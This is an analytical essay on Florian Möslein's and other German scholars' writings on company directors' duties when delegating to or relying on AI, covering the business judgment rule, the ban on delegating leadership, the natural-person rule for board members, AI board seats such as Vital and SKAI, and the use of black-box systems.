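# Florian Möslein on directors' duties, the business judgment rule and algorithmic decision-making

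## German directors' duties and Möslein's writings on AI

Since 2017, Florian Möslein, a law professor at the University of Marburg, has examined what company law requires of directors who rely on an algorithm. Legislators wrote the rules on directors with human beings in mind, but Möslein holds that these rules also govern the use of artificial intelligence (AI). In his view, directors may delegate tasks and some decisions to AI, but they must choose and supervise the system with care and keep the ultimate management of the company themselves. He adds that they may one day have to consult AI. He first compared the law of several countries and later concentrated on the German stock corporation (Aktiengesellschaft), the usual form for large companies that need capital. Other German company lawyers dispute parts of his account.

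### The Vital case

Möslein's *Robots in the Boardroom*, which he circulated as a draft in 2017, starts from 2014 press reports that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, had put an algorithm on its board of directors. The algorithm, Vital (short for Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences), looked for trends in historical data that people would miss. It reportedly voted on investments like a human member and helped to approve two. One newspaper called it the world's first AI company director.

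Möslein's account of Vital is more modest than the press version. Vital never became a director under Hong Kong law. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the founding partner who created it, explained in 2017 that the human directors treated it as a board member with observer status, and someone else at the firm had admitted in 2014 that it was not yet what one would call AI. In his Glasgow lecture *Robots in the Boardroom*, Möslein (2020) said that Vital had "no real voting right". Strohn (2018), in *Die Rolle des Aufsichtsrats beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, repeated the press version that Vital had full voting rights. He cited Möslein for the appointment but gave no source for the voting rights. Möslein's version is better supported, since it goes back to the person who built the algorithm.

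The vote may matter less to the legal question than it seems. Strohn adds that the board decided on an investment only after Vital had supplied the data. If that is right, Vital had a part in every investment decision as an observer without a vote, and the human directors were still responsible for the result. Möslein is mainly interested in what those directors owe the company when they rely on such a system.

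### Two boards and two provisions

A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board (Vorstand, or "the board" for short) runs the company. The supervisory board (Aufsichtsrat) appoints, monitors and advises the members of the management board. Its own members serve part-time and rely heavily on the management board's reports. British and American companies usually have a single board that does both jobs.

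Most of the discussion about AI concerns two provisions of the *Stock Corporation Act* (1965), or AktG. Under § 76(1), the management board must lead the company on its own responsibility. Langenbucher (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Leitungsentscheidung des Vorstands*, describes this as a demand for "ownership", meaning that the board must take responsibility for its leadership decisions even if others inside or outside the company would decide faster or with more expertise. German lawyers derive from § 76(1) a ban on delegating the core of management, though they disagree about where that core begins.

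The other provision is *§ 93 AktG*, which sets the duty of care and the liability for breaching it. The first sentence of its first paragraph requires board members to apply the care of a diligent and conscientious manager. According to FAU's *Aktien- und GmbH-Recht* (2026), a set of lecture slides from the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, this duty is objective and general, and supplements the more specific duties in the Act. Because the duty is objective, directors are judged against a competent manager in the same position and cannot plead personal inexperience. The statute for the smaller limited liability company (GmbH) words its managers' duty almost identically.

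Taken alone, sentence 1 would leave directors exposed to hindsight. A court that looks at a failed investment years later can easily conclude that a careful manager would have seen the failure coming. Sentence 2 therefore contains the business judgment rule, under which a director commits no breach if certain conditions hold:

- **A business decision.** Möslein (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in der aktienrechtlichen Organtrias*, gives the usual two marks of such a decision: it rests on a forecast, and the director has a choice between alternatives. Whether to develop a new drug is a business decision.
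- **Adequate information.** The director need not gather everything there is to know, because information costs time and money.
- **The good of the company.** The director must take the decision for the company's benefit.
- **Reasonable belief.** The director need not have been right about the information or the benefit. It is enough that they could reasonably believe, when they decided, that they were acting on adequate information and for the company's good.

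Langenbucher points out that a decision on a legal question, such as whether a capital increase is lawful, does not meet the first condition because it is not a business decision. Nor is a bank's measurement of its risks, since banking law prescribes it. The supervisory board, to which § 116 AktG extends the standards of § 93, has no business discretion when it checks the management board's past conduct, since, as Strohn puts it, the managers either breached their duties or did not. It does have discretion when it advises on future plans.

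Lawyers argue most about the second condition. In 2008 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, appeared to require GmbH managers to exhaust all available sources of information. Möslein contrasts this with a 2011 decision in which the court relied on the milder wording of the Act. Langenbucher reports that the courts still tend to review a board's information rather closely, while many academics want restraint because the legislature meant to curb judgment in hindsight. AI is relevant to the business judgment rule mainly here, as a source of information that a board may use or neglect.

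Where the rule does not apply, a court applies the general standard in sentence 1. Directors who have breached their duties are jointly and severally liable to the company for damages. If it is disputed whether they exercised due care, they bear the burden of proof under § 93(2). Strohn connects this reversal of the burden of proof with the board's duty to account for its management to the supervisory board, which must pursue any claim for damages it finds to exist.

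Directors have few defences. A lawful resolution of the shareholders' meeting releases a director from liability to the company, but approval by the supervisory board does not. If the company insures its directors, each must still bear at least 10 percent of the damage, up to a cap of at least one and a half times their fixed annual pay. Claims expire after ten years in listed companies and after five in others. A director of a listed company who relied on an AI forecast may therefore have to show, nearly a decade later, what the system produced and why it was reasonable to trust it.

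### From assistance to replacement

Möslein classifies the ways a board can use AI on a scale taken from a 2016 blog post by the consultancy PwC. The scale is based on who holds decision rights, meaning the authority to settle a question rather than just supply information about it. With assisted AI, machines carry out specific tasks and people keep every decision right. With augmented AI, people and machines share decision rights and learn from each other. With autonomous AI, machines end up with all the decision rights, either because people have come to trust them or because the decisions involve too much speed or data for a human. Möslein regards the scale as more a continuum than a set of separate steps.

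For company law, Möslein reduces the distinction between assisted, augmented and autonomous AI to one between support and replacement. Assisted and augmented AI count as support for human directors, while autonomous AI replaces them. "Support" is therefore a wider category than the word suggests. It includes both a program that summarises market data and one that decides certain questions itself while the directors decide the rest. Only the second involves handing over a decision right, so § 76(1) can become a problem before AI replaces the directors, and much of the difficulty arises within the support category.

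The line between support and replacement separates two bodies of law. The rules on delegation, supervision and information apply when AI supports directors, while replacing them raises the question of who can hold the office of director at all. Möslein calls a machine in that office a robo-director, and by 2023 he was describing the scenario as futuristic and setting it aside. Other scholars have continued to study it. Karl Döding's dissertation examines whether an AI on a corporate board would require changes to German company law, and which ones, according to the Max Planck Institute's notice about it, *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026).

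### Why the board, and why company law

AI could in principle support or replace anyone connected with a company, including shareholders, employees and creditors. Möslein starts with directors because he sees AI's main use in decisions under uncertainty, where it turns large amounts of data into predictions. He expects it to matter most on the board, where a company takes its most complex decisions. Directors choose among many strategic options, while a shareholder usually has only two, such as buying or selling, or voting yes or no. Directors also take more decisions than anybody else, because they handle daily business as well as strategy.

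The argument is plausible, but it relies too much on complexity, since better prediction would not improve every complex decision. In the same paper, Möslein reports that some economists at the time thought strategic choices also require judgment about what matters to a company, and that AI would not supply this judgment for the foreseeable future. Writing about supervisory boards in 2023, he found that AI was most likely to help with repetitive, rule-based checks on large numbers of transactions, which are very different from strategic decisions. He still thought the focus on the management board had "a certain justification", but added that lawyers had neglected everyone else.

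Möslein also complained that European company law reform neglected algorithmic decision-making. In March 2016 an expert group that advised the European Commission on company law published a report on digitalisation. The group defined the term as the representation of communication, in writing or sound, by electronic means, and an analysis for the European Parliament took much the same approach. Möslein compared the result to a "telephone or fax message 4.0". This definition limits digital company law to how people in and around a company send each other messages. It excludes the use of algorithms to help decide where the company invests, which Möslein thought was by far the more fundamental change.

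Later events support at least his point about the gap. In his Glasgow lecture he quoted the Commission's justice department, which had commissioned a study on AI and company law, as saying that the questions "have not yet been analysed". When the Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, he noted that the draft dealt primarily with products and markets, while companies were increasingly using AI for their own internal decisions.

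### The writings from 2017 to 2025

Möslein's writings on AI start with the draft of *Robots in the Boardroom*, which he summarised for a wider audience on the Oxford law faculty's blog in November 2017. It appeared in 2018 as a chapter of the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Woodrow Barfield and Ugo Pagallo, and a Turkish translation followed in 2021. The chapter is comparative, with cases and statutes from New Zealand, England, Delaware, Italy, Switzerland and Germany, among others. In it he raises nearly all the questions he later returned to: whether directors may delegate decisions to AI, whether they must, and whether a machine could replace them.

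Also in 2018, he extended the argument to German doctrine in an article in the *Zeitschrift für Wirtschaftsrecht* (ZIP), a business law journal (p. 204 onwards). Its title asks whether algorithms and AI might run companies. Strohn and Langenbucher both draw on it. Langenbucher cites page 208 for the position that AI may prepare a decision as long as the board remains "master of the process" (Herr des Verfahrens) and makes the decision itself. She cites page 209 for the view that directors should subject AI output to a plausibility check, their own critical review of advice received, and for the prediction that the law will increasingly expect them to consult AI. She also reports an analogy on page 211 to the rules on algorithmic trading, but other authors reject this analogy.

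Möslein followed this in 2020 with a short piece in *Der Aufsichtsrat*, a journal on supervisory boards (starting at page 2). According to his later citation of it, the piece added a distinction between AI as an instrument of supervision and AI as an object of supervision. A supervisory board may use AI to monitor management, and it may also have to monitor how the management board uses AI.

In his Glasgow lecture of 2 December 2020, Möslein played down the replacement of directors and focused on delegation and monitoring. He also identified a new source of detailed standards of care for directors who delegate to AI. No court had yet ruled on these standards, but the OECD and the European Union had both issued non-binding principles for AI in 2019. Möslein expected the principles to gain legal weight over time, as lawyers used them to spell out what directors' duties of care and loyalty require.

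Möslein's chapter on the "Organtrias", the three organs of the stock corporation, appeared in the open-access volume *Smart Regulation* (2023), edited by Wendland, Eisenberger and Niemann. Möslein extends the analysis from the management board to the supervisory board and the general meeting of shareholders, and finds that the duties differ in strictness. Supervisory board members must check that the systems they use for monitoring are fit for purpose. Ordinary shareholders act for themselves and are largely free to use AI as they like when they vote.

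The most recent text, Möslein (2025) in *Robots in the boardroom*, is a revised version of the English chapter. It covers the AI Act, by then in force, whose requirements boards must build into their oversight of the company. Because the Act is market-driven and has no specific provisions on AI in board decisions, Möslein concludes that company law still has to supply the basic framework for them. He also returns to the robo-director, which he had left out in 2023, and writes that company law may have to make room for AI as a director as the technology advances.

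## What a board may delegate to AI and what it must decide itself

In 2017 Möslein found no statute and no court decision on whether directors may hand decision rights to AI, so he argued by analogy from the rules on delegation to people. Directors have always delegated tasks to employees and outside firms because they cannot do everything themselves. Lawyers had already drawn a similar analogy for contracts that algorithms make. They applied rules from agency law, reasoning that an algorithm acts much like a human agent whatever its legal status.

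### From human delegates to machines

In many countries directors may delegate only if the company's articles allow it, and these clauses are usually written for human delegates. Möslein's example is Article 5 of the UK Model Articles, the default articles for British companies, which lets directors delegate their powers "to such person or committee" as they think fit. A machine is neither a person nor a committee, so read literally, Article 5 would allow at most assisted AI, where people keep all decision rights. Möslein instead reads the clause in light of its purpose, which is to let a company organise its management efficiently, and that purpose covers machines as well as people. He thinks the same reasoning would probably work in other countries, and concludes cautiously that the law does not rule out delegation to AI from the outset.

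Efficiency may not be the only purpose of the word "person", though. A human delegate has duties too, and the company can sue one who breaches them. Lieder (2022), in *From Corporate Governance to Algorithm Governance*, answers that an algorithm's lack of legal capacity does not matter here, because the board's own duties are decisive. This seems right, but directors then bear more of the responsibility, because the company cannot claim damages from an algorithm.

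Directors may not delegate the core of management. In *Dairy Containers v NZI Bank* (1995), a New Zealand judge held that directors may delegate powers and functions but "cannot delegate the management function itself". In *Bally's Grand*, a Delaware court held that they may not delegate duties "which lie at the heart of the management of the corporation". Neither formula specifies which decisions belong to the core. Swiss law is a little more explicit and forbids the board to delegate the *Oberleitung*, or ultimate direction. According to the legislative materials, this means setting the company's strategic goals, choosing the means to reach them and checking that the company pursues them. Möslein applies the same limit to AI and accepts that it is vague.

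Jung (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Management of Stock Corporations*, sets a stricter limit for Germany and Switzerland. He argues that the board may not delegate decision-making powers to AI because it must personally ensure the overall management of the company. But that reason supports a ban only for overall management, and Jung accepts that a board can and must delegate some day-to-day tasks. For routine decisions, Möslein's narrower limit fits Jung's reason better.

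### Preparing a decision and taking it

German lawyers traditionally distinguish leadership (*Leitung*) under § 76(1) AktG from ordinary management (*Geschäftsführung*), which the board may delegate. Leadership includes the tasks that the Act expressly gives to the board, such as reporting to the supervisory board. Lieder adds the company's strategic direction, business policy and organisation and, on the prevailing view, the decision whether and how far to use AI. The board must take leadership decisions itself, but others may prepare them and carry them out.

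In 2018, Möslein applied the second distinction to AI by demanding that the board remain "master of the process". This sounds stricter than his English draft, which lets directors delegate some decision rights. The two positions are compatible if the stricter one applies only to leadership. A retailer's board could then let an AI set thousands of prices a day, but would itself have to decide whether to close its shops and sell only online.

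The phrase "master of the process" also appears in the law on outsourcing. As Langenbucher explains, a company may outsource entire activities, and even contract with another firm to run its business, as long as the board keeps overall control. The board controls employees through its right to give them instructions, and outside firms through its right to end the contract. It needs some equivalent control over software. Lieder proposes that the person responsible must always be able to switch the system off, and he derives this from § 91(2) AktG, which obliges the board to detect threats to the company's existence early.

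Seibt, another company lawyer, questioned the distinction between preparing and taking a decision in 2009, before anyone applied it to AI. He argued that shaping a decision necessarily prejudges it, and that shaping and taking are parts of one continuous process and cannot serve as sharp legal categories. Suppose a board wants to buy a competitor and an AI reduces two hundred candidates to three. The directors debate the three at length and choose one. Formally they have taken the decision, but the system has excluded 197 companies that no director looked at, and whoever set its criteria may have settled the outcome before the meeting began.

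Langenbucher agrees with Seibt and adds that a board decision is usually a bundle of smaller decisions that influence one another. Nobody can be sure how the overall decision would have turned out if one part had gone differently. AI makes this problem worse when directors trust it unusually strongly, because its forecast can then effectively determine the outcome even though the board still votes. The problem is older than AI, since human assistants and consultants have always shaped decisions in the same way.

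Langenbucher therefore replaces the either-or test with a graded one, based on how much the AI contributed and how important its contribution was. If a board hears of AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the structure of proteins, and decides to invest in a new drug, the AI only prompted the idea and the ban on delegation does not apply. At the other end of the scale, a board enters a new market because it relies on an AI's forecast, but the board has still taken the decision. She finds the ban breached only in a "largely theoretical" case, where the board gives up its power to decide altogether, for example under rules of procedure that make it the executor of an AI. Anything short of this falls under the duty of care, and courts should review a decision more strictly the more of its core the board has outsourced.

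### What remains of Möslein's line

In the takeover example, Langenbucher has the stronger argument. The distinction between preparing a decision and taking it cannot measure how much influence an AI had. Under that distinction, a board that votes on every proposal still takes its own decisions, even if it has followed the AI's recommendation every time for three years. Whether those directors were careful is a separate question under § 93 AktG.

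Möslein's line is more useful for arrangements that a board makes in advance. If a board resolves to be bound by an AI's recommendations on all acquisitions in one region, it has not given up all its power to decide, so Langenbucher's narrow reading may not cover the resolution. The resolution does cross Möslein's line, because the AI now makes a class of leadership decisions. The board could repeal the resolution at its next meeting, but that does not distinguish it from the rules of procedure in Langenbucher's own example, which the board could also repeal.

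Lieder, too, considers a blanket commitment to follow an AI's results incompatible with the board's responsibility. Langenbucher herself cites Noack, who thought it unlawful for a board's rules of procedure to let an AI decide tied votes. Such a rule leaves most decisions with the directors, so Noack's limit applies well before they have handed over all their decisions. In these cases Möslein's line has a practical advantage because it lets a board tell whether it may delegate before any damage occurs, while a breach of the duty of care usually comes up only when the company claims damages.

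### The natural-person rule

A machine cannot itself sit on the management board of a German stock corporation, because § 76(3) AktG requires members to be natural persons with full legal capacity. (Möslein's 2017 draft cites § 93(3) by mistake.) The same requirement applies to the supervisory board under § 100(1), and a company cannot change either rule in its articles. For banks, EU law also requires members of management bodies to be of good repute. Möslein thought a machine might acquire the necessary knowledge and skills, but could hardly acquire a reputation.

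Reading Article 5 of the Model Articles by its purpose opened it to machines, but that approach does not help here because "natural person" is unambiguous. *Der Menschenvorbehalt* (Ponßen 2024), a dissertation on the rule that reserves corporate leadership for humans, points to a provision with looser wording. A European company (SE) may have a single board, and the German statute bars only a "legal person" from membership. An AI without legal personality is not a legal person, so the wording alone would not exclude it. But the legislature explained that it meant to admit only natural persons, so the purpose of the rule does exclude machines.

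German lawmakers have never explained well why only natural persons may serve on the board. The official reason given in 1965 was that the "nature" of the office requires personal activity. Ponßen traces nearly the same formula back to the Stock Corporation Act of 1937, and the rule itself to a 1931 draft that included no reason for it. He considers the argument empty because a legal person may act as liquidator when a stock corporation is wound up, and the liquidator takes over the board's position entirely. A company can therefore do the job, and the legislature simply chose to reserve it for humans.

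Lieder offers a better reason, which is that algorithms and legal persons lack personal liability and accountability. This works well for algorithms but less well for companies, which have assets and can pay damages. Lieder thinks the legislature could admit AI directors but should not. If it did, he would require a liability fund or compulsory insurance for the AI, and strict liability for companies that appoint one. Ponßen gives the rule qualified support. He thinks it may prove its worth by keeping humans responsible where machines are more efficient.

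Some countries are less restrictive. When Möslein wrote, British law required at least one human director but allowed companies to fill the other seats, although Parliament had already passed a ban that was not yet in force. Liechtenstein also allowed legal entities to serve as directors. Delaware requires directors to be human, but its rules for officers, the executives whom the board appoints, refer only to "persons". Möslein thought such rules might allow someone to set up a company controlled by an AI and have that company take the seat.

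Jung rejects the idea that an AI can become a director even where legal entities may. He argues that an AI has no legal personality of its own and does not acquire any through a self-driving company, and that no jurisdiction yet recognises electronic persons. He is clearly right that the software cannot be appointed directly. Under Möslein's route, however, the director would be a company controlled by the AI, so the route depends on whether some country's law lets an AI control a company without a human behind it. Möslein relied on comparative work he had written with Shawn Bayern and others, which found that some jurisdictions might offer such structures. In 2017 he knew of no robot that had become a director in the legal sense.

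### AI board members since 2017

At the end of his 2017 draft, Möslein cited a World Economic Forum survey in which nearly half of the respondents expected the first AI on a company's board of directors by 2025. On the face of it, they were right. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, made a system called SKAI an independent voting member of its board in autumn 2025, according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI uses a Kazakh language model and analyses documents including the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai reported in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (2025) that it would be able to vote on strategic and financial matters. It first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025, chaired by the prime minister, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

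SKAI's seat on the board of Samruk-Kazyna goes further than Vital's observer status in Hong Kong. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, recounts that the fund notified the stock exchange that its sole shareholder, the government, had made SKAI an independent director. But Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law *On joint stock companies* allows only individuals on a board and forbids them to transfer their functions to others. The fund told an association of minority shareholders that a special statute lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov replies that this statute settles who elects the directors but creates no separate rule on who is eligible. His reading is more convincing, since the general law still applies wherever the special statute has no rule of its own.

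Ospanov is concerned with the board's decisions, not the appointment itself. A shareholder, or a director who was absent or voted against a decision, may challenge it in court if the board broke the law or the charter. SKAI cannot sign a ballot when the board votes in writing, and a person who signs for it may be carrying out a director's functions without authority. He advises investors to ask the fund for written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision.

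SKAI's practical influence is also uncertain. The news agency Fergana counted seven board members, so SKAI has one vote in seven. Media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the agency that people would write SKAI's prompts and the public would never learn how they framed them. IT specialists Fergana consulted dismissed the appointment as a publicity stunt.

International Holding Company (IHC), a large Abu Dhabi conglomerate, gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a more limited role. Fortune (2024) reported that the system would attend board meetings as a non-voting observer and help with risk assessment and compliance. It first did so on 6 May 2024, according to IHC (2024). Legally, it supports human directors, so the natural-person rule does not apply to it. The survey's respondents can therefore point to one AI with a formal board seat and a vote, but it probably holds that seat in breach of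 its country's company law.

### Steering a robo-director

Even if a country changed its appointment rules to allow robo-directors, company law would still need a way to influence them. It influences human directors partly through their own interests, since they fear losing money if they are held liable and work harder if their pay depends on the result. Möslein doubts that either method would work on a machine that cannot become insolvent and does not want to earn anything. A programmer could build in an aversion to losses, but the caution would then come from the code rather than from the threat of a claim.

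Möslein also expected the rules on conflicts of interest to become less important, because a machine has no personal reason to divert the company's assets. This looks too optimistic, since a machine with no interests of its own may still serve those of whoever configures it. Jung notes that human clients set an AI's goals and that its data may carry biases from their place of origin. According to the Max Planck Institute, Döding similarly finds in his 2026 dissertation that the conflict between shareholders and directors merely moves to a more technical level. He also finds that an AI director (*Leitungsagent*), his term for a machine on the management board, gives controlling shareholders a further advantage over the minority.

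Möslein predicted that, because incentives would fail, the law would shift from judging directors' conduct afterwards to checking algorithms beforehand. Before appointing a robo-director, a company might have to show that the system's code ensures lawful behaviour. Rules of conduct would move from the statute into the software, and inspectors would examine the algorithm in general, whereas courts now examine particular decisions.

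The prediction depends on Möslein's assumption that a "straightforward analysis" of a robo-director's code would make its future compliance much easier to foresee than a human's. This may hold for a program whose author wrote out each rule, but it fits newer systems poorly, such as the language model behind SKAI. That model gets its behaviour from training, which produces a vast set of numerical values that nobody can read like a list of instructions. The same model may also vote differently if someone rewords its prompt. Möslein noted that a machine's incentives depend on machine learning as well as on code, but he did not explore what this meant for inspecting it.

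Checks beforehand are still possible, but they have to rely largely on testing. Lieder, for instance, expects a board to test any AI in the company's own environment and to keep monitoring it in use. Tests cover only situations somebody anticipated, and boards regularly face new ones, so courts will probably keep judging conduct afterwards more than Möslein expected. It is disputed whether directors' duty of care allows them to rely at all on a system whose outputs nobody can explain.

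It is also unclear who would carry out the checks. Möslein thought that shareholders, supervisory boards and company-law courts lacked the technical knowledge. State agencies might have it, but he worried that their control would endanger private autonomy and entrepreneurial freedom. The worry makes sense, because company law largely lets directors decide how much risk a business should take. An agency that had to approve a robo-director could end up making that decision in advance.

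Ponßen discusses two models for such checks, both familiar from the history of company formation. The state could grant permission case by case, under a concession system, or a statute could set general conditions and allow anyone who meets them to go ahead. The second model would partly address Möslein's worry, since an agency could not refuse a system merely because it disliked the system's business strategy. Döding thinks the law's present tools cannot guide an AI's decisions, and that legislators who want to set limits may have to influence how developers build and train the systems.

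German law does not need to change for now, because it plainly requires human directors. Döding expects that if other countries admit AI directors, competition between legal systems will force German policymakers to consider doing the same. Kazakhstan and Abu Dhabi offer little sign of this yet, because Samruk-Kazyna appointed SKAI under a statute that still requires human directors, and IHC gave its system no vote.

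## Directors' duties when they choose and monitor AI

A management board that lawfully delegates a task to AI remains responsible for how it selects and monitors the system. The Stock Corporation Act has no special rule on either point. Möslein therefore draws on the duties of directors who delegate to people and of firms that trade securities by algorithm. Several German lawyers reject the comparison with trading firms.

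### Duties taken from human delegation

Möslein relies on *Re Barings (No 5)*, an English judgment from 1999, for directors' duties when they delegate to people. Barings, a London bank, collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid enormous losses. The judge accepted that directors may delegate tasks and may, to a reasonable extent, trust the people below them. But delegation "does not absolve a director from the duty to supervise". Directors must also maintain enough knowledge of the business to do their own job.

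Möslein infers from this that directors who use AI have several duties. They have to consider carefully which system to use and which tasks to give it. They have to instruct and supervise it as they would a human delegate, and people should double-check its decisions. Directors also need a basic understanding of how the system works, including the "technical guidelines" that drive it, but they do not have to follow the code in every detail. Möslein is tentative about these duties because those towards human delegates are themselves vague and differ from country to country.

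The duty to double-check is the most problematic. If employees had to review each of the thousands of prices a retailer's AI sets every day, the retailer would gain little from using it. Möslein also gives a looser, more workable standard, under which directors must "at least generally oversee" the selection and activities of their systems. In practice, this could mean limiting prices, checking samples and flagging unusual results. It also fits the Barings affair better. Leeson's superiors did not need to recheck each of his trades, but they should have asked why supposedly low-risk trading was so profitable.

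The "technical guidelines" of a trained model are also hard to identify, since it has no written rules. A director would have to ask what the supplier built and tested the model for, what data went into it and where it is known to fail.

### The comparison with algorithmic trading

Möslein found more specific duties in the German Securities Trading Act (WpHG). Its § 33(1a), now § 80(2), applies to securities firms that trade by algorithm. He takes over each of its demands in a more general form:

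- **Stability.** Trading systems must be resilient, have enough capacity and operate within set thresholds and ceilings. A board must likewise ensure that its AI is stable.
- **Errors.** A trading firm must prevent erroneous orders and malfunctions that could disturb the market. A board must ensure that its AI causes no fundamental management errors.
- **Legality.** Nobody may be able to use a trading system to break the rules against market abuse or the rules of the trading venue. A board must ensure that the AI's decisions comply with the law.

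Langenbucher names Dany, Zetzsche and Seidel as opponents of the analogy without giving their reasons, but the analogy has obvious weaknesses. German lawyers normally extend a statute by analogy only if the law has an unintended gap and the interests at stake are comparable. A gap is hard to find, because the general duty of care in § 93(1) AktG already covers how directors choose and supervise their tools. The legislature also seems to have regulated algorithms where it wanted to. Strohn points to broadly similar duties in the laws on investment funds, insurers and banks, but general company law has none.

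The two rules also serve different interests, since the trading rule mainly protects the market from a runaway system and § 93 protects the company from careless directors. A trading firm can define an erroneous order in advance, for example by its size or price, but nobody can define a bad acquisition that way, and company law is designed to let directors take risks that turn out badly. If a board had to guarantee that its AI made no fundamental errors, it would have a stricter duty for the AI's decisions than for its own.

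Möslein's list is still useful as a checklist. A careful board would want stable systems and lawful decisions anyway, and it can derive both requirements from § 93 without relying on the Securities Trading Act.

### The Ision judgment

German courts have said much more about directors who rely on human experts. The leading case concerns Ision, an internet company that later became insolvent. Ision had issued new shares in return for property instead of cash, known as a contribution in kind. The contribution in effect consisted of the company's own shares, which the law does not accept as payment. The insolvency administrator sued former members of both boards, although lawyers had advised on the transaction.

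In its judgment of 20 September 2011, the Federal Court of Justice set out when legal advice protects a director. A director who lacks the necessary expertise must consult an independent adviser qualified for the question at hand, describe the company's situation fully, disclose the necessary documents and then carefully check the answer for plausibility. The *BB-Rechtsprechungsreport zur Organhaftung 2010/2011* (2012) covers the judgment in its discussion of the need to take legal advice.

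In April 2015 the same court explained that, for this check, the director must ask whether the adviser had all the necessary information and worked through it, and whether the advice answers, without contradictions, the questions a layperson would ask. The check is not a legal review of the advice.

Möslein applied the plausibility check to AI in 2018. Langenbucher lists Noack, Zetzsche and Seidel as agreeing, so two of the lawyers who reject the trading analogy accept the analogy to an adviser. Most of the other Ision conditions can also be applied to AI. A qualified adviser corresponds to a system that performs well at this kind of task, and full disclosure corresponds to giving the system the right data.

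Langenbucher shows that independence is relevant to software too, because a board can choose its model, trim the data or rephrase its queries until it gets the forecast it wants. She considers this as impermissible as going from one law firm to the next until one writes a favourable opinion. A board could guard against it by settling the model and the question before anyone sees a result, and by recording failed attempts.

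Under Ision, a supervisory board member with special professional knowledge also owes a higher standard of care in that field, and the Universität Bremen lists the case under this rule. A machine-learning engineer on the supervisory board would therefore have to notice weaknesses in an AI system that colleagues could be excused for missing.

### Whether a board may use a black box

Elena Dubovitskaya and Annika Buchholz oppose this use of Ision in a 2023 article in the ZIP, which had also published Möslein's article. They object to black-box AI, meaning systems whose individual outputs people cannot explain. According to Langenbucher, they argue that no human can verify such a system's forecast, so a board may not use it. They discuss a solution in explainable AI, which is designed to show how it reached a result.

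If they are right, a strict ban would keep most current AI systems out of a board's decisions, because nobody can fully explain why a language model produced a particular answer.

Langenbucher replies that the argument would hold directors to a stricter standard than the court applied in Ision. A board hires an expert because it lacks the expert's knowledge. The court expected Ision's directors to compare the result of the legal opinion with their knowledge of the market, their experience and their intuition, not to write a better opinion. On her reading, the structure of the capital increase should have struck them as odd. Likewise, directors should look at an AI's forecast as experienced managers and follow up when something seems wrong, but they do not have to refute its calculations.

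But directors cannot talk a matter through with a machine as they would with a lawyer, so Langenbucher splits the plausibility check into two tasks. One is technical product control, which differs little from the care a company takes with other machines. The board must observe legal requirements and take account of certificates and market standards. It will usually need advice to choose a suitable system, and once the system is running, somebody must monitor it for errors and react to them.

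The other task, which she calls cognitive cooperation, is a critical engagement with the data. An AI forecast compares the present case with similar cases in the system's data. Langenbucher gives several ways in which this can go wrong:

- The data may predate a fundamental change such as a financial crisis, a pandemic or a war.
- They may work well in general but not for the market niche in which the company operates.
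- They may be inaccurate, for instance because they include unchecked material from social media.

A director can ask about all of these without understanding the calculations. Suppose an AI predicts strong demand for holiday flats in a region, and a director knows that the local airport is about to close. It is enough for the director to find out whether the data included the closure.

Langenbucher has the better reading of Ision, and the 2015 judgment supports it, but her reply does not fully answer Dubovitskaya and Buchholz's objection. A layperson can check the reasons in a legal opinion for gaps and contradictions, whereas a black box may provide only a number. A language model will give reasons on request, but they need not describe how it reached its answer. Suppliers of large models also rarely disclose all their training data, so a board may be able to examine only the data its own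 company put in.

Much then depends on whether the board can test the system against results. A bank that forecasts thousands of loan defaults soon learns how often its model is wrong. A company that asks an AI whether to enter the Indian market gets one answer and may wait ten years to find out if it was right. The bank can more easily justify using a black box, because a good record can partly substitute for an explanation. A careful board deciding whether to enter India would treat the AI's forecast as one argument among several.

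Intuition is also an uneven safeguard. Directors who rely on it will accept a wrong forecast that sounds sensible and may reject a correct one that surprises them, although surprising forecasts are often the most valuable. Langenbucher warns against both reactions, which psychologists call algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Directors should investigate when a forecast makes them uneasy, but they need technical control to catch the errors that cause no unease.

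### Where directors still need an explanation

Langenbucher thinks explainability matters in some cases. If a forecast is only one element of a business decision, the board can treat a possible error as a known risk and put a price on it. Explainability then matters only if it would reduce the risk significantly. It also matters when a legal rule requires someone to be able to reconstruct how the forecast was made.

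Her first example is risk management in banks, where the minimum requirements of the financial regulator BaFin address the explainability of models. Her second is discrimination. She would not allow a bank's board to base lending decisions solely on a black-box AI's proposals if the resulting loan portfolio indirectly discriminates against a protected group. A low default rate would not excuse the bank, because the model could predict defaults accurately and still disadvantage people unlawfully.

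Because of these exceptions, whether company law lets a board rely on a black-box system depends on what the board uses it for. The same board may be allowed to use an unexplained forecast to plan new branches but barred from using one to turn down borrowers.

### What the supervisory board can review

The supervisory board faces the problem indirectly, because it relies mainly on the management board's reports. It can also question the managers, which Strohn calls a very effective tool, but he wonders how useful questions are when nobody knows the answer. If even the programmer cannot predict how a self-learning system will develop, the management board can report little more than where it uses the system and what its experience has been so far.

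Strohn concludes that the supervisory board cannot blame the managers for being unable to see into the black box, because opacity is inherent in the technology. The board can examine whether they were wrong to introduce the system at all, whether they noticed a harmful development too late or tried to cover it up, and whether they failed to set up and test an effective monitoring system under the early-detection duty in § 91(2) AktG.

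Strohn expects a supervisory board advising on future uses of AI to weigh the risks and opportunities with the management board. Avoiding self-learning AI is the safest course and, for some companies, also the most sensible. But a maker of self-driving cars or medical robots may have to use it if its competitors do. Strohn does not regard using an AI that people cannot fully control as unlawful in itself, which puts him closer to Langenbucher than to Dubovitskaya and Buchholz.

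In return, he demands that the company tell shareholders, potential investors and business partners that it works with self-learning AI, and describe the area in which there is a risk it cannot control. It should do this in the annual report and in the supervisory board's report to the general meeting. Investors may put money into a highly risky business, but they should know that it is one.

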